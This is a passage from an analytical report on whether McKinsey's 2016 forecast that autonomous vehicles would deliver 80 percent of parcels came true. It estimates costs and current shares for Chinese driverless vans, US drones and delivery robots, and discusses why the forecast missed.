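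Comparisons of monthly costs involve the same confusion. 刘 (2026), in *无人配送车驶入规模化路口*, compares a courier in one of China's largest cities, at RMB 7,000 to 9,000 a month, with a van at about RMB 2,500 a month when its price is spread over three years. But the van doesn't climb stairs, so a carrier that buys one can't simply dismiss the courier, and the fair comparison is with a driver who makes the same trip.

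Liu also reports a rough estimate that about 33,000 autonomous vans, the 60 percent of China's total that replace people in last-mile work, save more than RMB 2 billion a year in labour. That is about RMB 5,000 per van per month, close to one driver's wage and well below what a big-city courier costs.

### Loading, supervision and routes

Managers who look at a whole operation report smaller savings than those who look at one van. The Wuhan hub cut its operating costs by 40 to 50 percent, and the head of the Yueyang outlet says the vans cut costs by nearly half. In 刘's article, Wang Xuan, who runs the van developer Yisen Power, claims only "20 percent or more", even though he sells the technology.

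Loading may explain part of the difference. Workers still load these vans by hand, and the carrier J&T's outlet in Juye, which uses five of the vans to serve village stations, needs two sorters to fill them. If workers cost RMB 30 an hour and take five seconds to load each parcel and another five to unload it, this adds RMB 0.08 a parcel, which equals the dealer's figure for the journey.

The effect on the saving depends on who used to load and unload the parcels. If sorters and station staff always did it, the cost falls from RMB 0.32 to RMB 0.16, and the saving shrinks from 67 percent to 50 percent. If the driver did it within a normal working day, only the autonomous van has an extra cost, and the cost falls from RMB 0.24 to RMB 0.16, a saving of a third. The five-second figure is illustrative, but Browning also says that the saving depends on how much of the work around the journey carriers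 can automate.

Supervision costs more on difficult roads. 齐鲁晚报's reporters followed vans around Juye and saw them stop for about 30 seconds to assess an illegally parked car or a dead traffic light before moving on. In narrow village lanes and at roadworks, staff had to steer them remotely. Heavy rain and fog slow the vans, and extreme weather stops them, so the carrier needs somebody else to move the parcels on those days.

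The formula also leaves out the cost of preparing a route. Technicians in Juye map every route in person and send a van to test it before the service starts. They have to do this again when an outlet adds a stop or the county resurfaces a road, and a local service provider calls the process slow and expensive. This cost matters little on a shuttle run, because the van may repeat the same trip a thousand times. A van that delivers to homes goes to different addresses every day, so it would need a map of the whole district, including every place it might stop.

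### Waiting for the recipient

The kind of locker van McKinsey expected has to wait at the kerb for each recipient. The effect on m can be estimated from the London rounds, where each customer took about 6.1 minutes of the courier's day, 2.3 with the van moving and 3.8 with it parked.

If recipients reach the kerb within 3.8 minutes on average, the autonomous van serves at least as many customers an hour as the courier. If they take five minutes, it serves 17 percent fewer, and the reconstructed saving falls from a third to about 19 percent. Even 19 percent may be too high, because the London couriers served about two customers from each parking place, while a locker van would have to stop outside nearly every building and would therefore have more trouble parking.

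Failed handovers also reduce the saving. Parcels that failed the first time in central London needed 2.4 attempts on average, so a 10 percent failure rate means an average of 1.14 attempts per parcel. A driverless van can't try a neighbour when nobody is in, as a courier can, so more of its first attempts might fail. If a quarter failed, the average would rise to 1.35, which alone would cut the saving from a third to about 20 percent. With the five-minute wait as well, the saving would be about 4 percent.

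No carrier has measured a 25 percent failure rate for such vans, and customers who choose their own time slot might miss far fewer deliveries. Carriers could also send missed parcels to a locker after one attempt. But a small change in how people behave at the kerb can evidently eliminate most of the saving McKinsey expected.

One service in the Chinese city of Qingdao delivers single orders to customers in the street. It charges RMB 9.9 within a 30-kilometre range, according to China Daily's *Driverless delivery cars transform courier sector* (2026), and customers scan a code on the van to collect their goods. That price may not cover the service's costs, particularly during a price war. Still, it is 165 times Li Li's RMB 0.06, which shows how much a shuttle run saves by carrying many parcels on one trip. At iResearch's monthly cost, about nine such orders a day would pay for the van, not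 counting supervision or idle time.

### Robots and drones

In April 2026 the British bank Barclays estimated that delivering restaurant meals by pavement robot or drone costs $5 to $7 an order in early markets with high wages, $3 to $4 less than using a human rider (Siddarth S, 2026, *Robots, drones could slash global food delivery costs to $1 per order*, Reuters). Barclays thinks the cost could fall to $1 in the long term.

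News outlets disagree about how much a rider costs compared with the machine's eventual $1. Reuters gives $8 to $9 as the potential saving, which would put the rider's cost at $9 to $10. RetailDetail's *Robots and drones will soon replace food delivery drivers* (2026) gives $8 to $9 as the rider's cost. Both ranges fit Barclays's current figures, which imply that a rider costs $8 to $11. Either way, the machine would eventually be almost 90 percent cheaper.

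Barclays's own estimate of the benefit to delivery platforms is more cautious. It assumes a saving of about $4 an order and comes to $16 billion a year, which implies about four billion orders. That total doesn't rely on the $1 that robots and drones might eventually achieve.

To reach $1 an order, robots will need much less supervision or many more orders per hour. In Sacra's *Zach Rash & Daniel Singer, CEO & CBO of Coco Robotics*, executives of the pavement-robot company Coco talk about one operator safely overseeing ten or more robots and about making delivery ten times cheaper. If an operator costs $20 an hour and oversees ten robots that each complete two orders an hour, supervision alone costs $1 an order, leaving nothing for the robot, its battery or its repairs. With 30 robots per operator, each completing three orders an hour, supervision falls to about 22 cents an order, and a total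 of $1 becomes conceivable.

Automation could also reduce the cost of failed orders. Coco's executives say that human drivers are 95 to 98 percent reliable and that their own service has to reach 99 percent, then 99.9 percent. If each failed order costs the platform a $30 refund, human failures add $0.60 to $1.50 to the average order, while failures in a 99 percent reliable service would add $0.30. The saving of $0.30 to $1.20 an order is much smaller than the $3 to $4 that Barclays estimates robots and drones already save on the delivery itself. It also relies on Coco's own figures, and the 99 percent is a target.

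The meal figures don't apply to parcels, because a rider carries only one or two orders per trip, while a parcel van brings more than a hundred items into the neighbourhood together. At the London pace, a parcel courier therefore costs about €1.50 an item, even on a €20 wage. A robot that costs $5 to $7 a trip is clearly cheaper than a rider but far more expensive than a parcel courier. At $1 a trip it would be cheaper than both, provided that a person didn't have to bring the parcels to the robot first.

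The same formula applies to drones. The International Transport Forum modelled a drone that carries one parcel at up to 80 km an hour. At that speed, a round trip to a customer five kilometres away takes 7.5 minutes. If loading, lowering the parcel and changing the battery take another 7.5 minutes, the drone makes four deliveries an hour. To match a London courier's €1.50 a parcel, it can cost at most €6 an hour, including supervision. If one person supervises ten drones, supervision costs €2 an hour for each drone, which leaves €4 for the aircraft, its batteries, maintenance and insurance.

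On a rural round where a courier delivers only five parcels an hour, each parcel costs €4.90, and the same drone breaks even at almost €20 an hour. This comparison applies only to parcels light enough for a drone to carry. If the courier has to drive to the same village anyway with a heavier parcel, taking the light one along costs almost nothing, so the drone saves very little.

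## What share of parcels do autonomous vehicles carry now?

In China, driverless vans probably carry about 1 percent of parcels, nearly all of them only as far as a pick-up station. In the United States, drones deliver about 0.02 percent of parcels to customers. McKinsey had expected autonomous vehicles to carry 80 percent. The Chinese and US figures are estimates based on what companies, cities and trade bodies have published. The Chinese figure could be several times too low, because operators report very different numbers of parcels per van.

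### How many vans China has

At the end of 2024, just over 6,000 driverless delivery vans were in commercial operation in China, according to People's Daily. They had delivered "hundreds of millions" of orders in total, fewer than two days of Chinese parcels at the 2025 rate. By the end of July 2025, courier outlets alone were using about 15,000 vans. Lu, who takes that count from the research platform Tongqu Youdao, says outlets ordered more than 60 percent of them after manufacturers began offering discounts in the second quarter.

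The China Federation of Logistics and Purchasing, a trade body, put the national fleet at more than 55,000 in its survey for the first half of 2026. Liu reports that this was nearly double the number a year earlier.

These counts don't all cover the same vans. If the fleet nearly doubled to 55,000, it had about 28,000 vans in mid-2025, and courier outlets had only a little over half of them. Guangming Daily's *数智时代，快递业质效再跃升* (2026), a report on automation at Chinese carriers, gives an industry count of nearly 50,000 as late as August 2026. The gap between 50,000 and 55,000 matters little because the number of parcels per van is far less certain.

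### How many parcels the vans carry

According to Guangming Daily, Chinese carriers handled 198.95 billion parcels in 2025, or about 545 million a day. If each of 55,000 vans carries p parcels a day, the vans' share is 55,000 × p ÷ 545 million. The table shows this share for five reported values of p. Its last column includes only the vans that replace manual work in the last mile, which are 60 percent of the total, or about 33,000.

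| Where the load figure comes from | Parcels per van per day | Share, all 55,000 vans | Share, 33,000 last-mile vans |
|---|---|---|---|
| ZTO's whole fleet, 2025 | 100 | 1.0% | 0.6% |
| All vans in Shenzhen, June 2026 | 126 | 1.3% | 0.8% |
| All vans in Shenzhen, July 2025 | 330 | 3.3% | 2.0% |
| SF Express's vans in Shenzhen, July 2025 | 900 | 9% | 5% |
| One Yunda outlet in Yueyang, 2025 | 1,700 | 17% | 10% |

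The lower rows describe the busiest vans. Yunda's outlet has six vans, which serve more than 50 communities from one depot. ZTO's average covers more than 2,000 vans in over 200 cities, so it is a much better guide to how an ordinary van performs.

The figure for SF Express, another large carrier, looks more solid because it covers 80 vans, but it conflicts with another count from the same city. An SF manager says in the Shenzhen Development and Reform Commission's *City builds China's first urban unmanned delivery network* (2025) that the vans "can handle" 72,000 parcels a day outside peak periods, or 2.2 million a month. Yet a local industry association, whose figures Lu reports, counted only 750,000 parcels in August 2025 for all 320 vans in Shenzhen, plus 150,000 orders of fresh produce. The manager may have meant the vans' full capacity. The association may also record a batch of parcels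 as one delivery, in which case the low rows of the table understate the share.

The 330 in the table comes from the city's transport bureau, which in July 2025 reported more than 100,000 orders a day for about 300 vans. Later counts are much lower. The association's August figures come to 91 deliveries per van per day, including produce. China Daily reported that 432 vans made 1.02 million deliveries in September, or 79 per van per day. In June 2026 the average was 126. Three of the four citywide counts are therefore close to ZTO's average, and the most likely national share is around 1 percent, though 3 percent is possible.

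Even the first row may be too high, since the calculation assumes that every van works every day and carries only parcels. China Daily mentions vans that carry perishable food and refrigerated medicines, and others that stay inside industrial parks. During the peach harvest in Wuxi, SF used more than 20 vans to move fruit between orchards and collection points. In rural Xinjiang, vans carry two or three parcels a trip to villages 60 km away. A parcel that crosses a city in one van and goes to the pick-up station in another may also count twice among the vans' deliveries but only once in the national total.

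Zhou Qing, a co-founder of the van maker Zelos, gave a similarly low figure, telling reporters that the country has more than 30,000 Zelos vans but that they account for less than 1 percent of urban delivery. Urban delivery covers more than parcels, so this isn't a direct check on the estimate, but Zhou sells the vans and has little reason to understate how common they are.

Autonomous vans would have to move 436 million parcels a day to carry 80 percent of China's total. That would take about 4.4 million vans if each moved as many parcels as ZTO's average van, but only about 260,000 if each moved as many as the vans in Yueyang.

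### How many of those parcels reach a door

Nearly all of this traffic consists of shuttle runs. In Beijing's Shunyi district, for example, the delivery platform Meituan sends vans to transfer points, and couriers cover what the company calls the "last hundred meters".

McKinsey's forecast was about parcels that machines deliver directly to the recipient, at the kerb or the door. Few driverless vans in China do this. The closest example is a service in Qingdao that brings single orders to customers in the street. The city has roughly 1,150 driverless vans of all kinds. If they all did only this work and each served 100 customers a day, they would make 115,000 deliveries, or 0.02 percent of China's daily parcels. It would take about 50 such cities to reach 1 percent. The real number in Qingdao must be far smaller, because many of the vans do other work and some orders are groceries rather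 than parcels, such as the beer, sausage and nuts ordered by the one customer China Daily describes.

### Drones in the United States

Americans received 23.1 billion parcels in 2025, about 63 million a day, according to the *Parcel Shipping Index* (2026), an annual count by the shipping-services company Pitney Bowes. FreightWaves' *Amazon overtakes US Postal Service as largest parcel carrier* reports that ShipMatrix, a consultancy, estimates 91 million parcels each weekday. Over 260 weekdays, that comes to 23.7 billion, close to the Pitney Bowes figure.

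The number of drone deliveries is harder to establish. In a letter to the federal air-safety regulator about its plans for drone delivery, the California Attorney General (2026) said the exact number of past flights was undisclosed, and inferred from a regulator's draft that earlier approvals had allowed perhaps 500 flights a day. Any newer estimate has to rely on company announcements, which tend to report round milestones.

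Walmart has the largest total. Walmart (2026) announced its millionth drone delivery in late May 2026 and said it had made 40 percent of them in a single quarter. By 5 November the total had passed two million, according to a company release in Ohlemeier (2026), *Walmart Expands Nation's Largest Retail Drone Delivery Operation*. A million deliveries in about 160 days is roughly 6,000 a day. The pace may have been higher over the summer, since *Amazon, Uber, DoorDash, and Walmart are taking the delivery wars* (Sataua, 2026) quotes Walmart as "approaching 2 million" by 21 August, which would mean up to 12,000 a day since May.

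Greenawalt (2026), of Amazon, reports in *Amazon Prime Air drone delivery is expanding to nearly 500 US cities* that the company delivered hundreds of thousands of packages by drone from 11 American sites between January and mid-August 2026. That is under 4,400 a day if the total was below a million. Amazon's carriers deliver nearly 20 million packages a day in the United States, so drones deliver fewer than one in 4,000 of them.

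Limited coverage, rather than weight, keeps that share so small. Each site serves about 175 square miles, so all 11 together cover an area roughly the size of Delaware. Greenawalt writes that more than 60 percent of the items customers buy most often are light and small enough for the drone.

Walmart and Amazon together make between 10,000 and 16,000 drone deliveries a day, or 0.016 to 0.026 percent of American parcels. Adding the drone companies' own totals would mostly count the same flights again, because Wing and Zipline both fly for Walmart. Wing, a sister company of Google, had made "well over one million" deliveries by June, according to sUAS News' *Wing and Walmart name seven new markets for drone delivery service* (2026). Zipline told Fortune that it makes a delivery somewhere in the world every 20 seconds, or 4,320 a day. Even if all of Zipline's deliveries were in the United States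 and none were for Walmart, they would add only 0.007 percentage points.

The share is overstated in one respect, because it includes drone deliveries that parcel statistics probably never counted. Walmart's customers use drones for eggs, ground beef and cake frosting as well as phone chargers, and much of this replaces a trip to the shop. Drones are also a small part of Walmart's own business. eMarketer's *Walmart and Wing aim to reach 40 million US consumers via drone* compares Walmart's first million drone deliveries with the more than 3.5 billion items it delivered the same or next day in one quarter.

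Restaurant meals should be counted separately from parcels. DoorDash, which mostly delivers meals, had made tens of thousands of drone deliveries by August 2026, less than 0.001 percent of the more than 10 billion orders it had handled since it began. Pavement robots also carry mainly meals. To reach 1 percent of American parcels, robots would have to deliver about 630,000 a day. At 20 trips a day each, that would take more than 31,000 robots carrying only parcels.

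A thousand driverless vans that each carried 100 parcels a day would add only 0.16 percentage points to the autonomous share of American parcels. That would be eight times the drones' share, but a five-hundredth of what McKinsey expected.

### Britain and Germany

Britain has very few drone deliveries. Popa (2026), in *Amazon's drone fleet is expanding sixfold in America*, reports that the company's only British site, in Darlington in the north of England, may make no more than 100 deliveries a day and may fly only on weekdays, in daylight and in fair weather. In a year with 260 weekdays, it could deliver at most 26,000 packages. Britons already received about 900 million parcels a year around 2016, and 26,000 is less than 0.003 percent of that total. One of the drones came down in a garden on 29 July 2026, and accident investigators opened an inquiry. Amazon's permission to fly there runs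 out on 31 December.

Some delivery vehicles for British roads are still prototypes. The London company Minimal launched a small driverless delivery vehicle in December 2026, but it plans to begin road trials only in the second quarter of 2027 and to put the vehicle into service in 2028, according to Robotics & Automation News' *Minimal launches autonomous delivery vehicle built in London* (2026).

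No measurement is available for Germany, so this is a rough upper limit. China Daily lists Germany among more than 15 foreign markets of Neolix, which had deployed just over 10,000 vehicles worldwide by September 2025. If a tenth of them, 1,000 vans, ran in Germany and each carried 100 parcels every day, they would deliver 36.5 million parcels a year. McKinsey expected German volume to double to about 5 billion parcels by 2025. The vans' share would be 0.7 percent at that volume, or 1.5 percent if volume did not grow at all. The German fleet is probably much smaller than 1,000, since Neolix's main customers are Chinese courier firms.

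### How the other predictions turned out

McKinsey predicted the parcel market much better than it predicted the use of autonomous vehicles. It expected American volume to double to about 25 billion parcels by 2025. Pitney Bowes counts 11.5 billion parcels in 2016 and 23.1 billion in 2025, which is almost exactly double but 8 percent below the forecast. Growth was less steady than in McKinsey's extrapolation. Volume rose by 27 percent in 2020, the first year of the pandemic, and by another 11 percent in 2021, then barely changed for two years.

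The forecast for fast delivery is harder to check. McKinsey expected same-day and instant delivery to reach 20 to 25 percent of the market by 2025. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, says the company has delivered more than 500 million same-day packages "in 2026 so far", according to FreightWaves' *Amazon to scale up drone delivery in 2026, CEO says* (2026). That is about 2 percent of a year's American parcels. Even if the full-year total were four times as high, it would be under 9 percent, and other retailers would have to deliver more same-day parcels than Amazon for the share to reach 20 percent.

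Counting meals and groceries changes the result. Zipline estimates that Americans receive 5.5 billion instant deliveries a year, excluding those by Amazon, UPS and FedEx. Adding those 5.5 billion to both the fast deliveries and the total gives about 6 billion fast deliveries out of 28.6 billion, or 21 percent. By that measure McKinsey was right, but the estimate comes from a company that sells instant delivery, and most of the orders are presumably meals and groceries, which parcel carriers never handled.

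McKinsey also expected about 250,000 delivery drones in the United States. The FAA's *Drones by the Numbers* (2025), from the air-safety regulator, lists 453,635 commercial registrations in November 2025, covering every use from film-making to roof inspection. GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, puts the number of commercial drones in use at more than a million, again for all purposes. Neither figure separates out parcel drones, but their number can be roughly estimated from delivery counts. If each drone makes 20 deliveries a day, Walmart and Amazon need 500 to 800 drones. At two a day, they need 5,000 to 8,000, so McKinsey's figure was at least 30 times too high.

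The closest evidence on crowdsourced delivery is Pitney Bowes' category of "other" carriers, which combines regional firms with start-ups that often use gig-style networks. Their volume rose from 0.8 billion parcels in 2024 to 1.8 billion in 2025, or 8 percent of the American market. Platform couriers carry only part of that volume, so the prediction of "a minor role" still seems fair for crowdsourced delivery of parcels, although it may not for much longer. The prediction would be wrong for meals, since couriers on platforms such as DoorDash deliver millions a day.

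| What McKinsey expected | What happened | Verdict | Source for the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 25 billion US parcels in 2025, a doubling | 23.1 billion, twice the 2016 volume | Nearly right | Pitney Bowes |
| Same-day and instant delivery at 20 to 25 percent by 2025 | About 21 percent of US deliveries if meals and groceries count, probably far less for parcels alone | Depends on the definition | FreightWaves, Sataua |
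| About 250,000 US delivery drones | Probably hundreds, at most several thousand | Wrong | Estimate from Ohlemeier, Sataua and Greenawalt |
| Fixed parcel lockers unlikely to take off | European and American carriers report savings of 30 to 40 percent from lockers and shops | Probably wrong | Amar and colleagues |
| Crowdsourced delivery in a minor role | Under 8 percent of US parcels among start-ups and regional carriers, but growing fast | Roughly right for parcels | Pitney Bowes |
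| High-wage countries first, little change in developing ones | China has more than 55,000 vans, while US drones carry about 0.02 percent of parcels | Wrong if China counts as developing | Liu, Greenawalt |
| Regulatory obstacles overcome within ten years | More than 100 Chinese cities have opened roads to the vans, but rules still differ by city, and Amazon's British site has a daily cap | Partly right | People's Daily, Liu, Popa |

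The conclusion about lockers is the least certain, because we can't tell from a cost advantage how many parcels go through them, though McKinsey soon seemed to change its view.

### The 80 percent claim in 2025 and in 2026

China probably had about 41,000 autonomous vans by the end of 2025, the date most people attach to the forecast. That estimate is halfway between the two mid-year figures. The vans would have carried 0.75 percent of the country's parcels if each had carried ZTO's average number, or 13 percent if each had carried as many as those at the Yunda outlet.

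In the United States, the share was much smaller in 2025 than it is now. Walmart made 400,000 of its first million drone deliveries between February and April 2026, which leaves at most 600,000 for all the years before. Even if it had made all of those in 2025, they would have been only 0.003 percent of that year's parcels. Amazon aimed for a million drone deliveries in 2026. Even if it had made that many in 2025, the two companies together would have carried less than 0.01 percent of parcels.

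McKinsey's report used a ten-year period, which extends the forecast by nine months to September 2026. If China's fleet kept growing at the previous year's pace, it had reached about 62,000 vans by then. Based on the 2025 parcel volume, those vans would carry 1.1 percent of parcels at ZTO's average number of parcels per van and 19 percent at Yunda's. American drones had reached about 0.02 percent.

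The claim is therefore wrong for both dates, by nearly the same margin. Even if every van in China carried as many parcels as a van at the busiest outlet, and every parcel that reached a station counted as delivered, the share would be less than a quarter of the claimed 80 percent. McKinsey made its forecast mainly for high-wage countries and for delivery to the recipient, so the American figure is the fairer test, and it is about 4,000 times too small. The bolder forecast for consumer parcels missed by even more.

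## Why did the projection miss, and are newer forecasts better?

McKinsey's projection missed mainly because a self-driving vehicle still can't complete an ordinary delivery by itself, and because carriers had cheaper ways to save the same money. Delays in developing the technology and getting permission to use it also contributed, but they don't explain why the vans now working in China take parcels only as far as pick-up stations.

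High wages, which McKinsey expected to drive the adoption of autonomous vans, turned out to be neither sufficient nor necessary for it. Germany has few of these vans, even though its minimum wage in 2026 was €13.90 an hour, above the €10 to €12 at which McKinsey thought they would break even. China has more than 55,000 of them, although a van driver there earns about €4 an hour.

No study has measured how much each cause contributed. The best available test is whether the machines spread in places where one obstacle was missing.

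### The robots that Amazon and FedEx gave up

Amazon began testing Scout, a six-wheeled pavement robot, in January 2019, with six machines in Snohomish County, north of Seattle. FedEx launched a robot called Roxo the same year. Both companies gave up on the robots in October 2022.

Amazon said it would stop live tests of its Scout delivery robot because the programme did not completely meet customers' needs (Reuters, *Amazon abandons live tests of Scout home delivery robot*, 2022). Crowe's *Amazon ends testing of Scout delivery robots* (2022) cites a Bloomberg report that the company was winding down experiments as its sales growth slowed. FedEx gave a more financial reason for ending its Roxo robot, which it had been testing for three years (Gizmodo, *FedEx Gives Up On Its ‘Roxo’ Delivery Robot*). An executive told staff that Roxo "did not meet necessary near-term value requirements" (Robotics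 24/7, *FedEx Shuts Down Roxo Same Day Delivery Service*).

Neither Amazon nor FedEx blamed its robot's driving when it cancelled the project, though companies rarely explain such decisions in full. In the early trials, an employee walked beside each of Amazon's Scout robots, so they saved no labour. FedEx evidently didn't expect savings soon enough to keep paying for the research.

Autonomous vans also arrived late, and almost nine in ten of China's entered service after 2024. Late technology therefore explains much of the timing, but it isn't the whole explanation, because very few of the vans that now drive reliably take parcels to people's homes.

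### The last few metres

If the handover is the main obstacle, delivery machines should spread first where someone is already waiting or no one needs to be there. That is roughly what happened. Chinese vans take parcels to staffed stations, pavement robots bring hot meals to waiting customers, and American drones lower small items into suburban gardens. Machines have made the least progress in delivering ordinary parcels to people who live in flats and may be out.

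The International Transport Forum found the same obstacle when it modelled drones in a city. Its drones could not hover over pavements and had to unload in parking bays for delivery vehicles, so customers had to go out to meet them. It judged rooftop landing sites unworkable on a large scale because many roofs slope or hold ventilation equipment, and because it is unclear who would be liable for an accident.

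McKinsey's van with lockers also makes the customer come outside, as a fixed locker does. The van stops closer to home but leaves after a few minutes, while the customer can go to a fixed locker at any time of day. McKinsey expected that fixed lockers would not become widely used, so it may never have compared its van with them, although they are the most similar alternative.

In March 2026 Amazon bought RIVR, whose robots have both wheels and legs and are meant to carry parcels to the doorstep, according to PYMNTS's *Last Mile Delivery news and trends*. Amazon already had more than a million robots in its operations.

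### Permission to fly and drive

In the United States, a company that wants to deliver parcels by drone beyond the operator's sight needs an air carrier certificate under Part 135, a set of rules written for charter flights and small airlines. The FAA's *Package Delivery by Drone (Part 135)* describes a five-phase application, an environmental review, and an exemption or waiver for flying out of sight. Applicants also need exemptions from rules that make no sense for a drone, such as the requirement to carry flight manuals on board. Seven operators obtained certificates between April 2019 and April 2025.

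A simpler rule, Part 108, has been slow to arrive. The FAA, the air-safety regulator, published its proposal on 7 August 2025, almost 11 months after the deadline Congress had set. The White House began reviewing the final version on 10 July 2026 and had not finished by 3 December, four days before the next legal deadline, according to *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* (Ryan, 2026). Under the proposal, drones would fly no higher than 400 feet (about 120 metres), from access-controlled sites and in areas the FAA has approved, according to the agency's *BVLOS Fact Sheet* (BVLOS means "beyond visual line of sight"). Crewed aircraft that don't broadcast their position would have to give way to drones in some airspace, a requirement the FAA reopened for public comment in January 2026.

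FAA's *Final Programmatic Environmental Assessment, Finding of No Significant Impact* (2026) estimates that deliveries under the new rule, Part 108, could begin one to two years after it is final, because industry standards have to come first. GAO found that FAA had not set specific actions or milestones for two-way communication between drones and other aircraft. Industry officials quoted in Aviation Week's *Waypoint* call the rule a starting point for operating at commercial scale.

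These rules have clearly slowed drones down, but they aren't the only limit. The busiest site proposed in any operator's own environmental review would make 1,000 deliveries a day. At that rate, Amazon's 11 American sites would make 11,000 a day, but together they averaged under 4,400 in the first seven and a half months of 2026. The comparison is rough, because some sites may have opened during the year or have lower limits, but it suggests that demand, weather or the number of aircraft also matters.

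Driverless vans come under different laws.

| Country | What a driverless van needs | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Compliance with federal vehicle standards, or an exemption, plus any permission the state requires | Rules differ from state to state |
| Germany | Approval of the vehicle by the federal motor transport authority and of its operating area by the state | Every new area needs approval, and a technical supervisor must be able to step in |
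| United Kingdom | For now, a trial in which a person on board or at a distance can take control | In 2025 the government expected the Automated Vehicles Act 2024 to take full effect only in the second half of 2027 |
| China | Permission from each city or county | No uniform national standard for safety or for sharing roads with other traffic |

The idea that permission was the obstacle fits Britain, but it fits Germany and the United States less well. Germany has had a law for driverless vehicles since 2021, but no large fleet of driverless parcel vans has followed. In 2020 the American road-safety regulator allowed the Californian company Nuro to build up to 5,000 small delivery vehicles without mirrors or a windscreen. Nuro never built that many, and in 2024 it turned to licensing its driving software.

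Chinese companies complain about regulation too. According to Liu, many van makers call road access and the law their most pressing problem, and several say the technology is ahead of the rules, though they have an interest in saying so. Still, China has by far the largest known fleet without a national standard or uniform access to roads, so it is hard to blame slow approval for most of the gap between China and Germany.

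### Cheaper ways to save the same money

Carriers estimate that lockers and pick-up shops save 30 to 40 percent, while McKinsey expected autonomous vans to save 40 percent or more. Lockers also need no driving software or remote supervisor. A carrier could therefore get most of the promised saving years earlier, with equipment that already worked.

McKinsey itself came close to this conclusion in 2017, a year after the projection, when it ranked parcel boxes among its six best measures for urban delivery. Quartz reports that McKinsey expected the six to cut parcel costs by 25 to 50 percent. Cargo bikes also compete with automated delivery. In the International Transport Forum's model, they accounted for 12.7 percent of parcel transport, measured as weight times distance, and robots accounted for 3.9 percent.

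Subcontractors and platform couriers also reduce the incentive to automate. Suppose, for illustration, that a carrier's own courier costs €1.50 a parcel and an autonomous van would cost €1. If a subcontractor charges €1.20, automation saves only 20 cents a parcel instead of 50, and the carrier has to buy vans that the subcontractor would otherwise have supplied. A platform courier who brings a car and is paid by the trip also costs the carrier nothing when there is no work, whereas an idle van still costs money.

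The US Postal Service gave shippers another option in January 2026, when it began taking bids for access to its last-mile network, according to PYMNTS. A retailer that can add its parcels to a postal worker's existing round has less reason to pay for its own fleet.

The evidence for lockers is fairly good, since carriers report the savings themselves. It is weaker for subcontractors and platforms. Their growth shows that carriers wanted cheap, flexible labour, but nobody knows how many autonomous vans the carriers would otherwise have bought.

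### Why China leads

McKinsey expected no major technological change in developing countries because labour there would stay cheap. Cheap labour does make automation less worthwhile, but autonomous vans in China now cost so little more than ordinary ones that saving even a low wage covers the difference.

Price is also the explanation with the best evidence. Courier outlets ordered most of the vans they had by July 2025 after manufacturers began offering discounts that spring. The number of pick-up stations in China didn't suddenly rise that spring, so they can't explain the jump in orders. But cities were also opening more roads to the vans then, which may explain part of it.

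Investors are subsidizing some of those low prices. Neolix completed a funding round in October 2026 that brought its total funding to more than $1.4 billion, and its rival Zelos raised more than $300 million in February, Browning reports. Some suppliers are bidding below break-even, so China's lead may partly reflect a price war. Zhong Weiping, who heads the commercial vehicle committee of a Chinese car dealers' association, told the Chinese newspaper Economic Daily that he expects competition to intensify for three to five years, possibly with too much capital and duplicated investment.

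Cheap driverless vans wouldn't have been much use without somewhere to unload them. China's carriers already left a large share of parcels at neighbourhood stations, where staff could empty a van and send it back. Carriers elsewhere could only partly copy this, because a shopkeeper who accepts parcels can unload a driverless van, but an unstaffed locker needs someone to fill it, usually the driver today.

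Local permission also helped. Zhong argues that useful standards can only come from practical experience, so each place should run its own trial first. A city that wants the vans can therefore admit them without waiting for a national law. In March 2026, Shenzhen became the first city to open its roads to them at night. A 2024 national action plan also encouraged city officials by calling for lower logistics costs relative to the size of the economy. The drawbacks of local permission are that a maker has to start again in each new place, and that companies often settle safety questions while the vans are on the road.

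Of the three, price probably best explains why the fleet grew when it did, and the stations explain what the vans are used for. Permission seems to matter less, because German law also allows driverless vehicles in approved areas. Neolix's expansion abroad will provide a better test. If price matters most, its fleets should grow quickly wherever it can sell at close to Chinese prices. If they stay small there, the stations and permits were more important. Malaysia may be an early case. By October 2026, Neolix had run trials there for three months and was finishing a safety assessment required before it could apply for vehicle approval.

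### The cheapest option is not a forecast

McKinsey worked out which delivery method would be cheapest under certain conditions, then assumed carriers would adopt it. It did not address how likely those conditions were or how long carriers would take to replace their fleets.

McKinsey did not say how likely its 80 percent forecast was. Suppose it depended on four conditions: the vans work, the law allows them, customers accept them, and carriers can afford to switch. If each had an 80 percent chance of being met, and the four were independent, the chance of meeting them all would be only 41 percent. The actual chance would be higher because the conditions are linked, since regulators relax when a technology works well. But a forecaster who finds each condition plausible can easily be overconfident that all four will be met.

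The replacement of vans can be estimated with simple arithmetic. If vans last L years and carriers replace an equal number each year, then x years after they start buying only autonomous vans, the autonomous share of the fleet is:

x / L

If vans last eight years, replacing 80 percent of them takes 6.4 years. To reach that share by September 2026, every carrier would have had to stop buying ordinary vans in about April 2020. With parcel volume growing 7 percent a year, carriers would have bought more new vans, and the date would have been only about five months later. Even if vans lasted just five years, every carrier would have had to stop buying ordinary ones by September 2022, a month before Amazon and FedEx closed their robot programmes.

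This calculation assumes that autonomous and ordinary vans deliver the same number of parcels. Carriers could also have scrapped working vans early, but an old van is already paid for, so the new one would have to save enough to cover its entire price. Carriers would also switch gradually, starting with a few trial routes, so the first large orders would have had to come even earlier. McKinsey made its forecast in 2016, which left about four years to perfect the vans, change the law and build the factories.

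In McKinsey's defence, Joerss, Schröder and colleagues (2016) cautioned in *Parcel delivery*, the full report behind the projection, that they could not foresee the future and that the outcome depended on regulation, wages and public acceptance. Respondents to a 2017 American survey, cited by the International Transport Forum, were even more optimistic. Close to 30 percent expected delivery robots within a year, and another 50 percent by 2022.

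The forecast's conditions do not fully excuse the miss, because McKinsey also predicted how some of them would turn out. It expected regulation to stop being an obstacle within ten years, so failing to foresee slow regulation was one of its errors. Wages in its main markets were high enough to meet the forecast's condition. Public acceptance remains largely untested, since few households have been offered delivery by a driverless van with lockers.

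### How the newer forecasts compare

Newer forecasts tend to give numbers that outsiders can check more easily, but none of those below comes with a probability. Two are companies' own targets. The online retailer JD.com, which runs its own delivery network in China, has a five-year plan for 3 million robots, 1 million vehicles and 100,000 drones. It announced a related "Physical AI Acceleration Plan" on 9 September 2026, according to DIGITIMES's *JD.com's real target with 3 million robots* (2026). Amazon wants to deliver 500 million packages a year by drone by the end of the decade.

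| Forecast | Date | Author's interest | What would count as a hit |
|---|---|---|---|
| JD.com: 1 million vehicles and 100,000 drones within five years | Autumn 2025 | Wants to impress investors and get good prices from suppliers | That many machines delivering parcels on public roads and in the air by late 2030 |
| Amazon: 500 million drone deliveries a year | 2022 | Runs and promotes the service | 500 million packages delivered to customers during 2030 |
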